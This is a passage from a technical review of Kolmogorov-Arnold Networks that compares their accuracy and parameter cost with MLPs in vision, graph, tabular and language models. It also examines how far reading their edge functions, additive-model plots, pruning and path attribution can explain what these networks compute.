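KAN kernels were slightly better in the small and medium networks but had many more parameters. A three-by-three kernel has nine weights in a standard network and 135 parameters in a KAN with cubic splines and G = 10. (Bodner and colleagues' formula gives 108, but their published totals fit 135.) The differences are also small for a test set of 10,000 images, on which an accuracy near 89% has a standard error of about 0.3 points from sampling alone.

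The abstract claims competitive accuracy with up to 50% fewer parameters. The medium KAN comes within half a point of the large standard network with far fewer parameters, but the standard network with more convolutions beats both with 6,930. The large network was a weak baseline because it used its extra parameters for another dense layer instead of more kernels. Using KANs for the dense layers as well was even less parameter-efficient. A small network made entirely of KAN layers reached 88.01% accuracy with 22,800 parameters, while the medium standard network was more accurate with 3,020.

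Larger or noisier images may be harder still for KANs. *Can KAN Work?* (2024) tested KANs and convolutional KANs on classification and on labelling the pixels of images, and found them too sensitive to noise to perform well in practice. It proposed penalising oscillations in the splines and replacing some spline segments with straight lines, but both changes reduce the flexibility that was supposed to be the advantage of KANs.

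Another approach keeps ordinary convolutions and adds KAN layers elsewhere. U-KAN does this in a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image through successive layers and enlarges it again, with direct links between layers of the same resolution. *VikPath* (2026) lists segmentation and generation of medical images as uses of U-KAN. The convolutions and direct links could account for much of the performance. To isolate the contribution of the KAN layers, one would have to compare U-KAN with the same U-Net using MLPs of equal size in their place.

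### Graph networks and other hosts

Yang and Wang also put their grouped layer into a graph transformer with about 500,000 parameters, where attention gathers information from neighbouring nodes. On ZINC, which tests prediction of a molecular property, the error fell from 0.226 to 0.211, a drop of about one standard deviation of the published results. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 74.1% on CLUSTER and from 84.8% to 85.3% on PATTERN, which both test classification of nodes in artificial graphs. Only the gain on PATTERN is large compared with the variation between runs. These layers also share functions, so the results do not show how a graph network performs with a separate function on every edge of its KAN layers.

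In a transformer for tabular data, the grouped layer improved results on 14 of 15 datasets. The average area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, rose from 82.8% to 83.7%.

*KAN-Dreamer* (Shi and Luan, 2025) replaced only some of the MLPs in DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. It used KANs with Gaussian bumps for the parts that predict rewards and whether an episode will continue. On one simulated walking task, the modified program learned as well and trained as fast as the original. The replaced parts are small compared with the whole program, so this result is weak evidence about replacing the rest.

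Later projects use Yang and Wang's design. *KanAdapter* (2026) places the grouped rational layer in a small trainable module that adapts speech models, for the same reasons Yang and Wang abandoned splines. *VikPath* uses KAN-based layers in a vision transformer that learns to find paths around obstacles.

### Language models

Feed-forward layers contain most of the parameters in a language model, as *Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models* (2026) notes, so a better replacement could be valuable. In the most careful test so far, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) compared four types of feed-forward layer in models with about 13.8 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each type. They trained the models on BabyLM, a collection of about 10 million words of speech, much of it addressed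 to children.

Two of these were KAN variants with shared functions, one rational and one built from Chebyshev polynomials. The other two were an MLP with GELU and SwiGLU, a gated MLP that multiplies two sets of hidden values together. SwiGLU is a common choice in modern language models and therefore the more demanding baseline. The grammar tests present pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%:

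| Feed-forward layer | Validation loss | Main grammar test | Supplementary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| Chebyshev KAN | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| Rational KAN | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| GELU MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% |

Both KAN variants had a lower loss than the GELU MLP, but neither beat SwiGLU. On average, the rational KAN gave the correct next token about 2% more probability than the GELU MLP did. It also scored 0.7 points higher on the main grammar test, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but the GELU MLP did best on the supplementary test. Every model performed at chance on a test of world knowledge. The ranking by loss changed on a narrower training set of dialogues with a fictional fish, where the GELU MLP tied with the Chebyshev KAN and beat the rational KAN.

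KANs with unshared functions did worse. On a faster version of the main grammar test, models with spline KANs scored about 59%, compared with about 63% for the models in the table. Alves and Vicente's spline version has a single KAN layer per block, with 384 × 384 edge functions and no hidden nodes. Such a layer cannot multiply two of its inputs, while an MLP with a hidden layer can approximate the product. A spline KAN with a hidden layer might do better, but it would be larger and slower.

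Alves and Vicente also tried replacing each spline with a tiny MLP. At the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), this version had a perplexity of 20.96 on Wikipedia text, compared with 16.58 for the standard model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing among, so lower is better.

In a test with 286 million parameters, the rational KAN also fell behind. After 2,520 training steps on web text, its best version reached 0.890 bits per byte, compared with 0.846 for SwiGLU. Continuing to 5,040 steps reduced this to 0.862, still worse than SwiGLU at 2,520. The continuation reset the learning-rate schedule and had no matching SwiGLU run, so it doesn't show whether the gap would eventually close. The two larger tests give reason not to assume that the small gains in loss persist at scale, but with only one run per model, they don't prove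 that the gains disappear.

The KAN layers were also slower. Alves and Vicente estimated that the Chebyshev layer took 9.2 times as long as the MLP on an Apple M4 Pro, although it needed only about 0.7% more FLOPs. Multiplying by the weight matrices took 2 milliseconds in both, but evaluating the polynomials took another 18. Automatic optimisation of the code halved the total time. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, without that optimisation, the Chebyshev layer took 5.5 times as long as the MLP and the rational layer 4.5 times. Specialised code might recover much of the lost speed, as it did for KAT, but the effort would be justified only if the layers improved a language model's quality.

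### Whether anyone read the functions

Yang and Wang plotted the trained functions from all 12 blocks of the small KAT. Functions in the same layer looked alike, and most were close to a straight line of slope 1. Yang and Wang infer that the model learns relatively simple operations. But half of the functions started as such lines, so their shapes may partly reflect how little training changed them. When a function is nearly straight, the computation is left to the weights that follow it, and the plots do not show what those weights do.

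Bodner and colleagues looked for patterns in the splines of their convolutional networks and found none they could recognise. The curves varied widely between layers and between positions in a kernel. They concluded that the most natural way to understand a filter still seemed to be to look at what it does to an image, the usual method for ordinary convolutional networks. They had also switched off the penalties that help make small KANs readable, because the networks trained faster and performed better without them.

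Alves and Vicente went furthest, reconstructing all 884,736 edge functions in the feed-forward layers of a small language model. They used the spline version, which predicted text less accurately than the MLPs. The rational and Chebyshev versions that predicted text about as accurately as the MLPs have only a few shared functions per layer to inspect.

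## Evidence from additive models on reading shape functions

Statisticians were interpreting plots of one-variable curves long before anyone plotted a KAN's edge functions. They usually use generalized additive models, which have one curve per input and add the curves up. Such plots are about the easiest case for a reader, so any trouble people have with them is likely to be worse in a KAN with hidden layers.

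### Why an additive model can be read

A generalized additive model has the form

$$g(E[y])=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n),$$

where E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a constant and each $f_i$ is the shape function for one input. The modeller chooses the link function g in advance. For a numerical outcome g usually leaves its input unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome it is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of a yes.

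In an additive model, a single curve shows each input's entire contribution. If the curve for age rises by 0.7 between 50 and 60, a 60-year-old patient has log-odds 0.7 higher than an otherwise identical 50-year-old, whatever the other inputs are. That roughly doubles the odds. A reader can calculate a prediction by reading one value off each plot and adding them up.

The curves are also almost unique. If two additive models give the same output for every combination of inputs, then f₁ must change by the same amount in both when only x₁ changes, because the other terms stay fixed. The two versions of f₁ can therefore differ only by a constant, which software removes by centring each curve on zero. This reasoning applies only if x₁ varies in the data while the other inputs stay fixed. If x₂ always equals x₁², adding 5x₁² to f₁ and subtracting 5x₂ from f₂ changes both curves but leaves the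 prediction for every example the same.

### From smoothing splines to neural additive models

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced these models in 1986. They fitted the curves in turn, each to the part of the outcome that the others left unexplained. In 2012 Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke built the curves from boosted decision trees instead. Boosting adds small trees one at a time and fits each to the remaining errors. If every tree uses a single input, the trees for that input add up to a step-shaped curve. A year later they and Giles Hooker added terms for selected pairs of inputs, which one can plot as heatmaps. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the standard software for such models.

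The best-known example comes from Caruana and colleagues, who used an additive model in 2015 to predict deaths from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. This pattern was real, because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that protected them. Readers could see the pattern in the plot, but they needed medical knowledge to explain it.

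Because the terms are separate, a doctor can flatten the asthma term without changing the others. *GAM Changer* (2021) is an interactive editor for redrawing shape functions like this.

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replaced the trees with neural networks, one for each input, and added up their outputs. The resulting models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing additive models.

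A KAN with one layer and one output is also a generalized additive model. Its output is φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ), and a sigmoid at the end gives it the log-odds link. *Multivariate quantile regression via Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) calls the core element of any KAN "a small generalized additive model". But in a deeper KAN, only the first layer's additive models take the original inputs.

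### Different curves with the same accuracy

Strong correlation between inputs causes much the same trouble as exact dependence, which is rare in real data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are almost equal throughout the training data and the outcome is 2x₁. The models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ then fit about equally well, though the curve for x₂ is flat in the first, rising in the second and falling in the third. For a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, they predict 2, 1 and 3.

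In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted additive models in nine ways to ten classification datasets, which ranged from 457 to 284,807 examples. Four of the methods had almost the same average area under the ROC curve, between 86.4% and 86.6%.

Chang and colleagues compared models that predict reoffending, using the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. Three models scored between 74.2% and 74.5%. One, a variant of EBM that always adds the most useful tree next, showed no effect of race, while a spline model showed a strong one. In the spline model, risk also rose steeply with length of stay, which had no effect in the third model. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the standard EBM, its loss rose by only 0.1%. Predictive accuracy is therefore almost no help in deciding whether the curve for race should be flat. The variant that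 showed no effect of race may have moved that effect into the curves of correlated inputs.

The type of curve matters too. One input in a set of intensive-care records measures how well oxygen passes from the air into the blood. Doctors often skipped this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. EBM showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which would lead an alert reader to the filled-in values. The spline model could not reproduce the drop, and its curve was distorted between 300 and 600.

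KANs with B-splines probably have the same weakness. Over an input range of 600, a grid with G = 5 has intervals 120 units wide, far too wide to show a change at a single value. Tree-based models have the opposite problem, and produced sudden jumps even when Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth curve for blood pressure.

They generated such outcomes for six of the datasets, using the real inputs and five kinds of known additive models, so that they could compare the learned curves with the true ones. They then ranked the methods once by accuracy and once by closeness to the true curves. Spline models fell an average of 1.22 places from the first ranking to the second, the most of any method, compared with 0.47 for EBM. Accurate predictions were thus weaker evidence of correct curves for splines than for trees.

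One remedy is to look at many good models instead of one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) approximates the set of additive models that are nearly as accurate as the best, so users can see how much a curve varies across these models. But the models may use different subsets of the inputs. With 17 inputs, as in the intensive-care records, there are 131,072 possible subsets, and the paper does not resolve how a person could make sense of so many.

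### How hard the plots are to read

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked people how much mental effort the curves take. They recruited 83 participants and kept the 57 who answered all five questions of a test on line graphs. These participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, 144 curves from three kinds of additive model, with no labels to show what the curves were about. The number of peaks and valleys explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings.

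This gives KAN users a simple way to estimate how tiring a plot will be to read, but not whether readers will draw the right conclusions from it. Participants practised reading values off the curves, but Kruschel and colleagues measured the effort people reported. The flat curve for race in the Florida data has no peaks or valleys, so it would count as very easy to read, but it may hide an effect that the model has moved elsewhere.

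### What a second layer changes

For positive x and y, a [2,1,1] KAN can compute the product xy as exp(log x + log y). Its plot for x is a logarithm, steep at first and then flatter. Someone who read it as a shape function would conclude that x matters less and less as it grows. In fact the slope of the output with respect to x is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=e^{\log x+\log y}\cdot\frac{1}{x}=y,$$

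which doesn't depend on x at all. Raising x from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the output when y = 1 and 10 when y = 10. The plot correctly shows what x does to the hidden node. What x does to the output also depends on how steep the exponential is at that point, and therefore on y.

This network is still fairly easy to read. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, point out that one hidden node followed by one learned curve is a generalized additive model with an unknown link, a form statisticians have studied since the 1980s. A reader who recognises the last curve as an exponential can take the logarithm of the output and treat the rest as an ordinary additive model. Even without taking the logarithm, the reader knows that the output rises with x wherever the curve for x rises, because the exponential always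 rises.

With two hidden nodes, a reader may not even be able to tell from an input's curves whether increasing that input raises or lowers the output. In the [2,2,1] KAN that Liu and colleagues trained to multiply, the two edges leaving x carry x and x². Both curves rise for positive x, but whether the output rises depends on y. Going from x = 3 to x = 4 raises the output from 6 to 8 if y = 2, but lowers it from −6 to −8 if y = −2.

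Papers on KANs do not always distinguish one-layer networks from deeper ones. *Are Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?* (2025) describes each plotted curve as "the model's complete learned transformation for one input feature". That is true of a one-layer KAN, but in a deeper one the transformation also includes every later curve the signal passes through.

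### A comparison on particle collisions

*KAN We Improve on HEP Classification Tasks?* (Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh, 2025) compared one-layer and deeper KANs on the same task. The networks had to distinguish simulated collisions that produce a Higgs boson with a single top quark (the signal) from those that produce a Higgs boson with a top quark and its antiparticle (the background). They used 22 measurements of each collision and were trained on 100,000 collisions of each kind.

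In this task, the curves can be compared with a reference, the log-likelihood ratio of each measurement. For each value, this is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the signal to its frequency in the background. A value four times as common in the signal gets log 4 ≈ 1.4. If the measurements were independent within each class, the sum of these log-likelihood ratios would be the best possible classifier.

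Erdmann and colleagues plotted five of the inputs. The one-layer KAN's curves resembled the ratios, with some differences, such as in the height of one curve, as one would expect with correlated measurements. A [22,3,1] KAN has three curves for each input, and these clearly differed from both the ratios and the one-layer curves. The comparison is only visual, but a physicist who treated one of the three curves as evidence about the signal would have been misled.

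In the one-layer KAN, the average size of an edge's output ranked the inputs in much the same way as two standard measures of importance, but Erdmann and colleagues warn that in deeper KANs these sizes cannot be read directly as importance.

The one-layer KAN was less accurate. The table gives the background rejection when a classifier keeps 70% of the signal. A rejection of 10 means that one background event in ten gets through:

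| KAN shape | Edge functions | Background rejection |
|---|---|---|
| [22,1] | 22 | 11.4 |
| [22,3,1] | 69 | about 13 |
| [22,45,1] | 1,035 | 15.2 |

The one-layer KAN's accuracy was 81.5%, only about 1.5 points below that of the deeper networks, which Erdmann and colleagues call a moderate loss. By the other measure, it let through a third more background than the largest KAN, which could matter a great deal in a search for a rare process. It probably did worse partly because some measurements differ between the two classes mainly in how they correlate with others. For instance, the combined momentum of the two photons has almost the same distribution in both classes. A classifier has to consider two measurements together to use a difference in correlations, and a sum of separate curves cannot do this.

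### What additive KANs give up

Some researchers restrict their KANs to additive form. *GB–KAN* (Mohr and Frochte, 2026) boosts shallow KANs instead of trees, and according to Cheon and colleagues, the interpretable version of this method is additive. *Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolgomorov-Arnold Networks* (Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues, 2025) gives each input its own small KAN and adds up the results. It compares this additive model with a KAN that can combine inputs, on six medical datasets of at most 1,000 patients each. The additive model's accuracy ranged from 3 points lower to 4 points higher than the other KAN's, so the restriction sacrificed little accuracy.

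Their other comparisons are less informative. On the heart-disease data, the MLP and the neural additive model detected no cases, and both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.38, worse than guessing, so they had evidently not trained properly. Plain logistic regression reached 0.89 and the additive KAN 0.90, so on this measure the flexible curves barely improved on straight lines.

The formula that Almodóvar and colleagues extracted for heart disease shows how readable an additive KAN can be. It contains the term 1.4 × sex, so being male multiplies the predicted odds by e^1.4 ≈ 4, whatever the patient's other values. Age enters through two sine terms that are nearly the same wave and add up to about 2.2 sin(0.8a + 0.6), where a is age in standard deviations from the mean. This curve peaks at about a = 1.2, so the predicted risk falls slightly among the oldest people. The sample has only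 about 94 cases of heart disease, so this decline could easily be noise. One could check by training the model on many separate samples of 1,000 from the full survey's 253,680 records.

Cheon and colleagues found that the cost of additivity varies enormously between datasets. Their method, MJBoost, adds [n,1,1] KANs one at a time and fits each to the remaining error, usually on top of an additive model. The sum of these units has the form of a two-layer KAN. They then removed the units, or limited each to two inputs, and recorded the increase in test RMSE:

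| Dataset | Additive only | At most two inputs per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Abalone age | 3% | 2% |
| Power-plant output | 12% | 3% |
| Californian house prices | 23% | 5% |
| Concrete strength | 30% | 3% |
| Building energy efficiency | 215% | 32% |
| Aircraft-wing noise | 248% | 65% |

Across all seven datasets, including one on diabetes where the published averages imply almost no change, the mean increase was 75.7% for the additive model and 15.6% for the model with pairs. Two datasets account for most of both increases. A user therefore has to measure the increase on their own data, which they can easily do by fitting both kinds of model.

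Cheon and colleagues also have a way to get readable curves out of a model that is not additive. Instead of plotting the inner functions, they calculate the average output for each value of an input while the other inputs vary independently. Subtracting the overall average gives that input's main effect. The same calculation for two inputs at a time gives pair effects, and whatever is left involves three or more inputs. Statisticians call this a functional ANOVA. If x and y both range evenly from 1 to 3, the product becomes

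$$xy=4+2(x-2)+2(y-2)+(x-2)(y-2).$$

The plot for x is now a straight line with a slope of 2, which is the true effect of x on the output at the average value of y. The logarithm inside the KAN doesn't appear. The two main effects account for 96% of the variance, and the pair term for the other 4%.

One can calculate such averages for any model, including an MLP, but with many inputs this normally takes a lot of computation. In MJBoost, each unit depends on an input through only one inner curve, so the calculation is fast and essentially exact. The KAN structure therefore helps, though not in the way Liu and colleagues had in mind, since nobody has to look at an edge function.

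On 35 benchmark tasks, main and pair effects together reproduced a median of 99.2% of the variance in MJBoost's predictions. Dropping the rest raised the test error by a median of 4.1%, but made it about 20 times as large on one task. For aircraft-wing noise, main and pair effects explained 84% of the variance, but dropping the rest raised the error from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels. EBM, which directly fits only main and pair effects, had an error of 1.55 decibels. If a model has to be readable in full, it may therefore be better to train it in that form than to simplify a more complicated one.

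The method worked better on house prices around Seattle. The full model had a typical error of $100,200, the version with only main and pair effects $104,100, and EBM $105,300. The pair effects show that enlarging a house from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet adds $300,000 at one latitude and $268,000 further south. But the averages treat the inputs as independent even where they are not. The averages for location include nonexistent houses with a Seattle zip code and a latitude in the far south of the county.

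## Inspecting whole networks to see whether readable edge functions explain them

Papers on KANs often assume that someone who can read each edge function can understand the whole network. Azarpour and Kazemi, for example, argue that KANs are "interpretable in a mathematically meaningful sense" because people can inspect the learned functions and turn them into formulas. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), a review, adds that KANs isolate the influence of each input. That is true of one-layer KANs, which are additive models, but in a deeper KAN an input's influence depends on the other inputs.

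### Decomposability and simulatability

In a 2016 essay on what people mean by interpretability, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton distinguished two properties that this argument conflates. A model is decomposable if each of its parts, including its inputs, has an intuitive explanation. It is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. A linear model with 10,000 named inputs may be decomposable, but nobody could simulate it.

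The [2,2,1] KAN that Liu and colleagues trained to multiply two numbers has both properties. By contrast, the spline KAN that Alves and Vicente built into a small language model has 884,736 edge functions, and looking at each plot for ten seconds would take 102 days without a break. Any claim that such a network is interpretable therefore has to rest on decomposability, which requires more than a plot for every edge. A plot shows how one number depends on another, so a reader also needs to know what the two numbers mean.

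### What a hidden node stands for

In the first layer of a KAN, the horizontal axis of each plot is an input, such as a patient's age. In later layers, it is the value of a hidden node, which is the sum of the outputs of one curve from each node in the previous layer. If that layer has 384 nodes, a value of 2 could come from one large contribution or hundreds of small ones, and the edges leaving the node produce the same outputs in both cases.

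Ordinary networks have a similar problem. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds to many unrelated features. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that some neurons have to serve several features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two neurons:

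| Colour | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron responds to all three colours and has the same value for green and blue. The second responds to green and blue with opposite signs.

A KAN could use the same code. If its hidden nodes hold $h_1$ and $h_2$, the next layer can detect red with $\max(0, h_1)$, green with $\max(0, h_2)/0.87$ and blue with $\max(0, -h_2)/0.87$. These curves are very simple, but neither node stands for a colour. The code also fails when green and blue occur together, because the nodes then hold −1 and 0 and all three detectors return 0. A reader would not see this failure in any of the plots, because it comes from the way the colours share the nodes.

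*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes superposition as something an architecture permits, not an inevitable feature of deep networks. It adds that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. KANs permit both superposition and polysemantic nodes, since each node sums its inputs. How often trained KANs mix features is unknown, because research on superposition seems to have dealt only with ordinary networks. Flexible curves might even make it easier for features to share a node, since a spline could treat node values near 1 as a sign of one feature and values near 5 as a sign of another.

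### Different curves for the same network

Part of every hidden curve is arbitrary, even when the meaning of its node is clear. One can rescale the curves around a node, or move a constant from one incoming curve to another, without changing the network's output. A hidden node with n incoming edges has n free constants and one free scale factor, as long as the outgoing curves adjust to compensate. A parabola remains a parabola under these changes, but its height, vertical position and whether it opens upwards or downwards mean nothing by themselves.

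Scores that rank nodes or edges by importance often depend on arbitrary quantities. The original pruning score, for instance, uses the average size of an edge's output. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* that this score also depends on the data used to calculate it. They trained KANs with five hidden nodes on four functions from the original paper, with inputs from −1 to 1, and scored the nodes on the full range and on each half of it, over 50 runs. The ranking of the nodes varied greatly with the range, so two people who prune the same network with different data could keep different nodes and describe different mechanisms.

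Fan and colleagues propose scoring nodes by their Shapley value instead. A node's Shapley value is the average change in the network's mean output when that node is added, taken over every order in which the nodes could be added. The resulting rankings were more stable. For exp(J₀(20x) + y²), pruning by the original score kept nodes 0 and 1, while pruning by Shapley value kept nodes 0 and 4 and gave a more accurate network after retraining.

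But the Shapley score does not remove the ambiguity. In these networks the output is the sum of five edges, so a node's score, as Fan and colleagues define it, is the average output of the edge leaving it. Subtracting 1 from one edge's output and adding it to another's changes both scores by 1, although the network still computes the same function. A node that adds 1 to the output for half of the examples and subtracts 1 for the rest scores zero, even if the predictions depend heavily on it.

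### An audit of every edge in a language model

Alves and Vicente carried out the most thorough inspection of a large KAN so far. Their main subject was a six-layer transformer trained on dialogues with a fictional fish, with spline KANs of grid size 2 as its feed-forward layers. They reconstructed all 884,736 edge functions at 200 points each and measured how far each curve f was from a straight line:

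$$\text{nonlinearity}=\frac{\text{size of }(f-\text{best straight line})}{\text{size of }f}.$$

By this measure, 87.8% of the edges scored above 0.1, which Alves and Vicente count as meaningfully nonlinear, and only 0.4% were effectively inactive. Repeating the audit with three random seeds put the nonlinear share between 88.2% and 88.4%. It was also 88.4% in networks trained on BabyLM, the collection of speech used for their benchmark tests. The share rises to 97% with a threshold of 0.05 and falls to 67% with a threshold of 0.2.

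These curves show little about the effect of training. In an untrained network with the BabyLM settings, 88.7% of the edges were already nonlinear, because each edge contains a SiLU term and random spline coefficients. Alves and Vicente include this figure in the results table but do not discuss it. Nonlinearity also does not distinguish KANs from MLPs. When Alves and Vicente varied one input of an MLP layer and held the others at zero, the curves had a median score of 0.268, compared with 0.281 for the KAN.

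The score also changes when constants move between edges. On inputs from −1 to 1, the curve x² scores 0.67 and x² + 3 scores 0.09. Adding 3 to an x² edge and subtracting 3 from a neighbouring edge would therefore move the first edge into the linear group without changing any prediction. The stable percentages suggest that such shifts hardly affect the overall count, but they can mislead someone checking whether a particular edge is nonlinear.

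Alves and Vicente then tested whether the curves were simple. They checked how much of the variation between curves comes from mixing just four basic shapes. They also took the 50 most active edges in each layer and tried to fit each with one of six functions: a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic, a sigmoid, tanh and x·SiLU(x). A fit counted if it explained more than 99% of the curve's variance. They repeated both tests on networks with finer grids:

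| Grid size | Validation loss | Variation from four shapes | Active edges fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 75% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 62% | 1% |

(The main audit, also at grid size 2, gave 93.3% for the fits.)

The simplicity at grid size 2 comes mostly from the coarse grid. Each edge mixes only six fixed functions, five bumps and SiLU, so four shapes will capture nearly everything. Untrained networks also scored 99.9%. Cubics are likely to fit well for a similar reason. With two intervals, a cubic spline is two cubic pieces that agree in value, slope and curvature where they meet, so it has only one more free coefficient than a single cubic. It has four more at grid size 5 and nine more at grid size 10.

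About 63% of the most active edges passed the fitting test before training. After training, 93% to 97% passed, so training made the active edges simpler. The networks with finer grids could have learned equally simple curves, since their splines can reproduce any cubic, but they mostly did not.

The loss rose from 0.288 to 0.371 across the first three grid sizes, which means that the typical probability given to the correct token fell from about 75% to 69%. Alves and Vicente describe these losses as comparable, but the rise is about seven times the gap between the grid-2 KAN and the MLP, a gap they treat as clear evidence that the MLP is better. Poor training may therefore explain some of the rough curves at grid size 10. This is less likely at grid size 5, where the loss was only slightly higher than at grid size 2 and the share of good fits had already fallen sharply.

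The fits also cover only 300 edges, or 0.03% of the total. The other edges could be simpler or rougher. Each has a smaller effect, but hundreds of them feed into every node.

### Why a good cubic fit does not explain an edge

If a cubic matches the edge from node 57 to node 212 almost perfectly, a reader knows how node 212's value responds to node 57's. But both values are coordinates in the model's internal description of a piece of text, and nobody has established what either stands for. Node 57 might represent plural nouns, the topic of the conversation or a mixture of several things. Another 383 curves also feed into node 212, and later layers combine its value with those of other nodes.

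In the physics examples, the axes had names before training began, so a cubic that relates a turbine's power to the wind speed is a candidate for a law, and an engineer can test it on another turbine. Here a cubic only describes a curve, and it would fit most smooth curves well over a short enough range. Alves and Vicente present the fits as a check on smoothness, not as the discovery of symbolic laws, and write that claims about causal circuits would need separate interventions.

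### Removing edges

The simplest intervention is to delete an edge and see what happens. Alves and Vicente ranked the KAN's edges by activity, using only the reconstructed curves, and set the least active ones to zero. For comparison, they removed hidden neurons from an MLP, starting with those that had the smallest activations. The table shows how much the validation loss increased:

| Share removed | KAN edges, least active first | KAN edges, random | MLP neurons, least active first | MLP neurons, random |
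|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 |

Between 20% and 25% of the KAN's edges could be removed with a loss increase of less than 0.005. Removing edges at random raised the loss far more, so the activity ranking evidently identifies edges that matter less. However, the MLP tolerated pruning about as well, and up to 30%, removing its least active neurons was no better than removing random ones. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights was worse, and raised the loss by 0.072 at 30%. Pruning also does little to help a reader understand the KAN. Removing a quarter of the edges still leaves 663,552, and a reader who knows that an edge matters still has to work out what it does.

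In *Temporal Functional Circuits*, Mysore (2026) took interventions further in a study of forecasting. He argues that plotting an edge's spline does not explain a forecast, because the plot does not show which past measurements activated the edge, whether later layers used its output, or whether removing it would change the result. His model adds a correction from KANs to a linear forecast, and a learned gate controls the size of the correction. The model divides 336 past time steps into overlapping patches of 16 and converts them into about 1,300 numbers. The first layer of each KAN then has roughly 84,000 edges.

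Mysore ranked these edges by the difference between the highest and lowest points of their curves. On a set of weather measurements, deleting the top 50 raised the mean squared error by 0.15%, whereas deleting 50 random edges had no measurable effect. The ranking is therefore informative, but even the top edges have very little effect. The KANs as a whole were important to the forecasts, since their corrections were about 38% as large as the forecasts. Their effect must be spread over a great many edges, so studying the highest-ranked ones would explain only a tiny part of it. The top three all responded to the latest 16 time steps and had complicated shapes, and deleting any one of them had almost no effect.

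Another test separated the learned spline from the fixed SiLU term. On the weather data, removing only the splines from the top 20 edges did 41% as much damage as removing the edges completely. On measurements from an electricity transformer, it did 6% as much. A reader would examine the learned shape in a plot, but much of the effect of these edges came from the SiLU term, which every edge shares.

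Mysore also generated a signal in which each value depends on the values 3 and 12 steps earlier, and compared two ways of identifying those steps. His own method traces them through the KAN's edges. The alternative, integrated gradients, works on any differentiable network by adding up gradients as the input changes from a neutral baseline to its actual value. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.07, the edge method scored 0.44 and integrated gradients 0.53. Mysore points out that only the edge method shows which edges carry each dependence, but someone who just wants to know what the forecast depends on would do better to use integrated gradients.

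### Adding up the paths through a network

Another way to deal with large KANs is to give each edge a score and combine the scores along every path from an input to the output. The number of paths grows much faster than the number of edges. A [4,3,3,1] KAN has 24 edges and 36 paths. A stack of six layers of width 384 has about eight trillion paths between one input and one output, even without a transformer's attention steps and skip connections.

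Nobody has to list them. If one puts the edge scores of each layer in a table and multiplies the tables as matrices, the result is the sum over all paths. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) gives a formula of this kind for the importance of input i:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\text{paths from }i}\ \prod_{\text{edges on the path}}|\text{edge output}|,$$

where Z scales the scores so that one can compare them.

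The effects of individual paths do not sum to the output. A node that squares x + y returns 25 for x = 3 and y = 2. Alone, x would give 9 and y would give 4, and the remaining 12 comes from their interaction. Any rule that divides the output among the paths has to allocate that 12 as well.

This formula also depends on the arbitrary scale of each node. Suppose a KAN computes x + y by passing each input through its own hidden node, and both inputs equal 1. Each path scores 1 × 1 = 1, so the inputs are equally important. If the edge into x's node instead multiplies by 10 and the edge out of it divides by 10, the network still computes x + y, but the path for x scores 10 × 1 = 10, and x appears ten times as important as y. The attribution score in *KAN 2.0* avoids this problem because it uses ratios of standard deviations, which rescaling does not change. The published thermoelectric scores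 may also avoid it, if they came from the software's built-in method rather than the printed formula.

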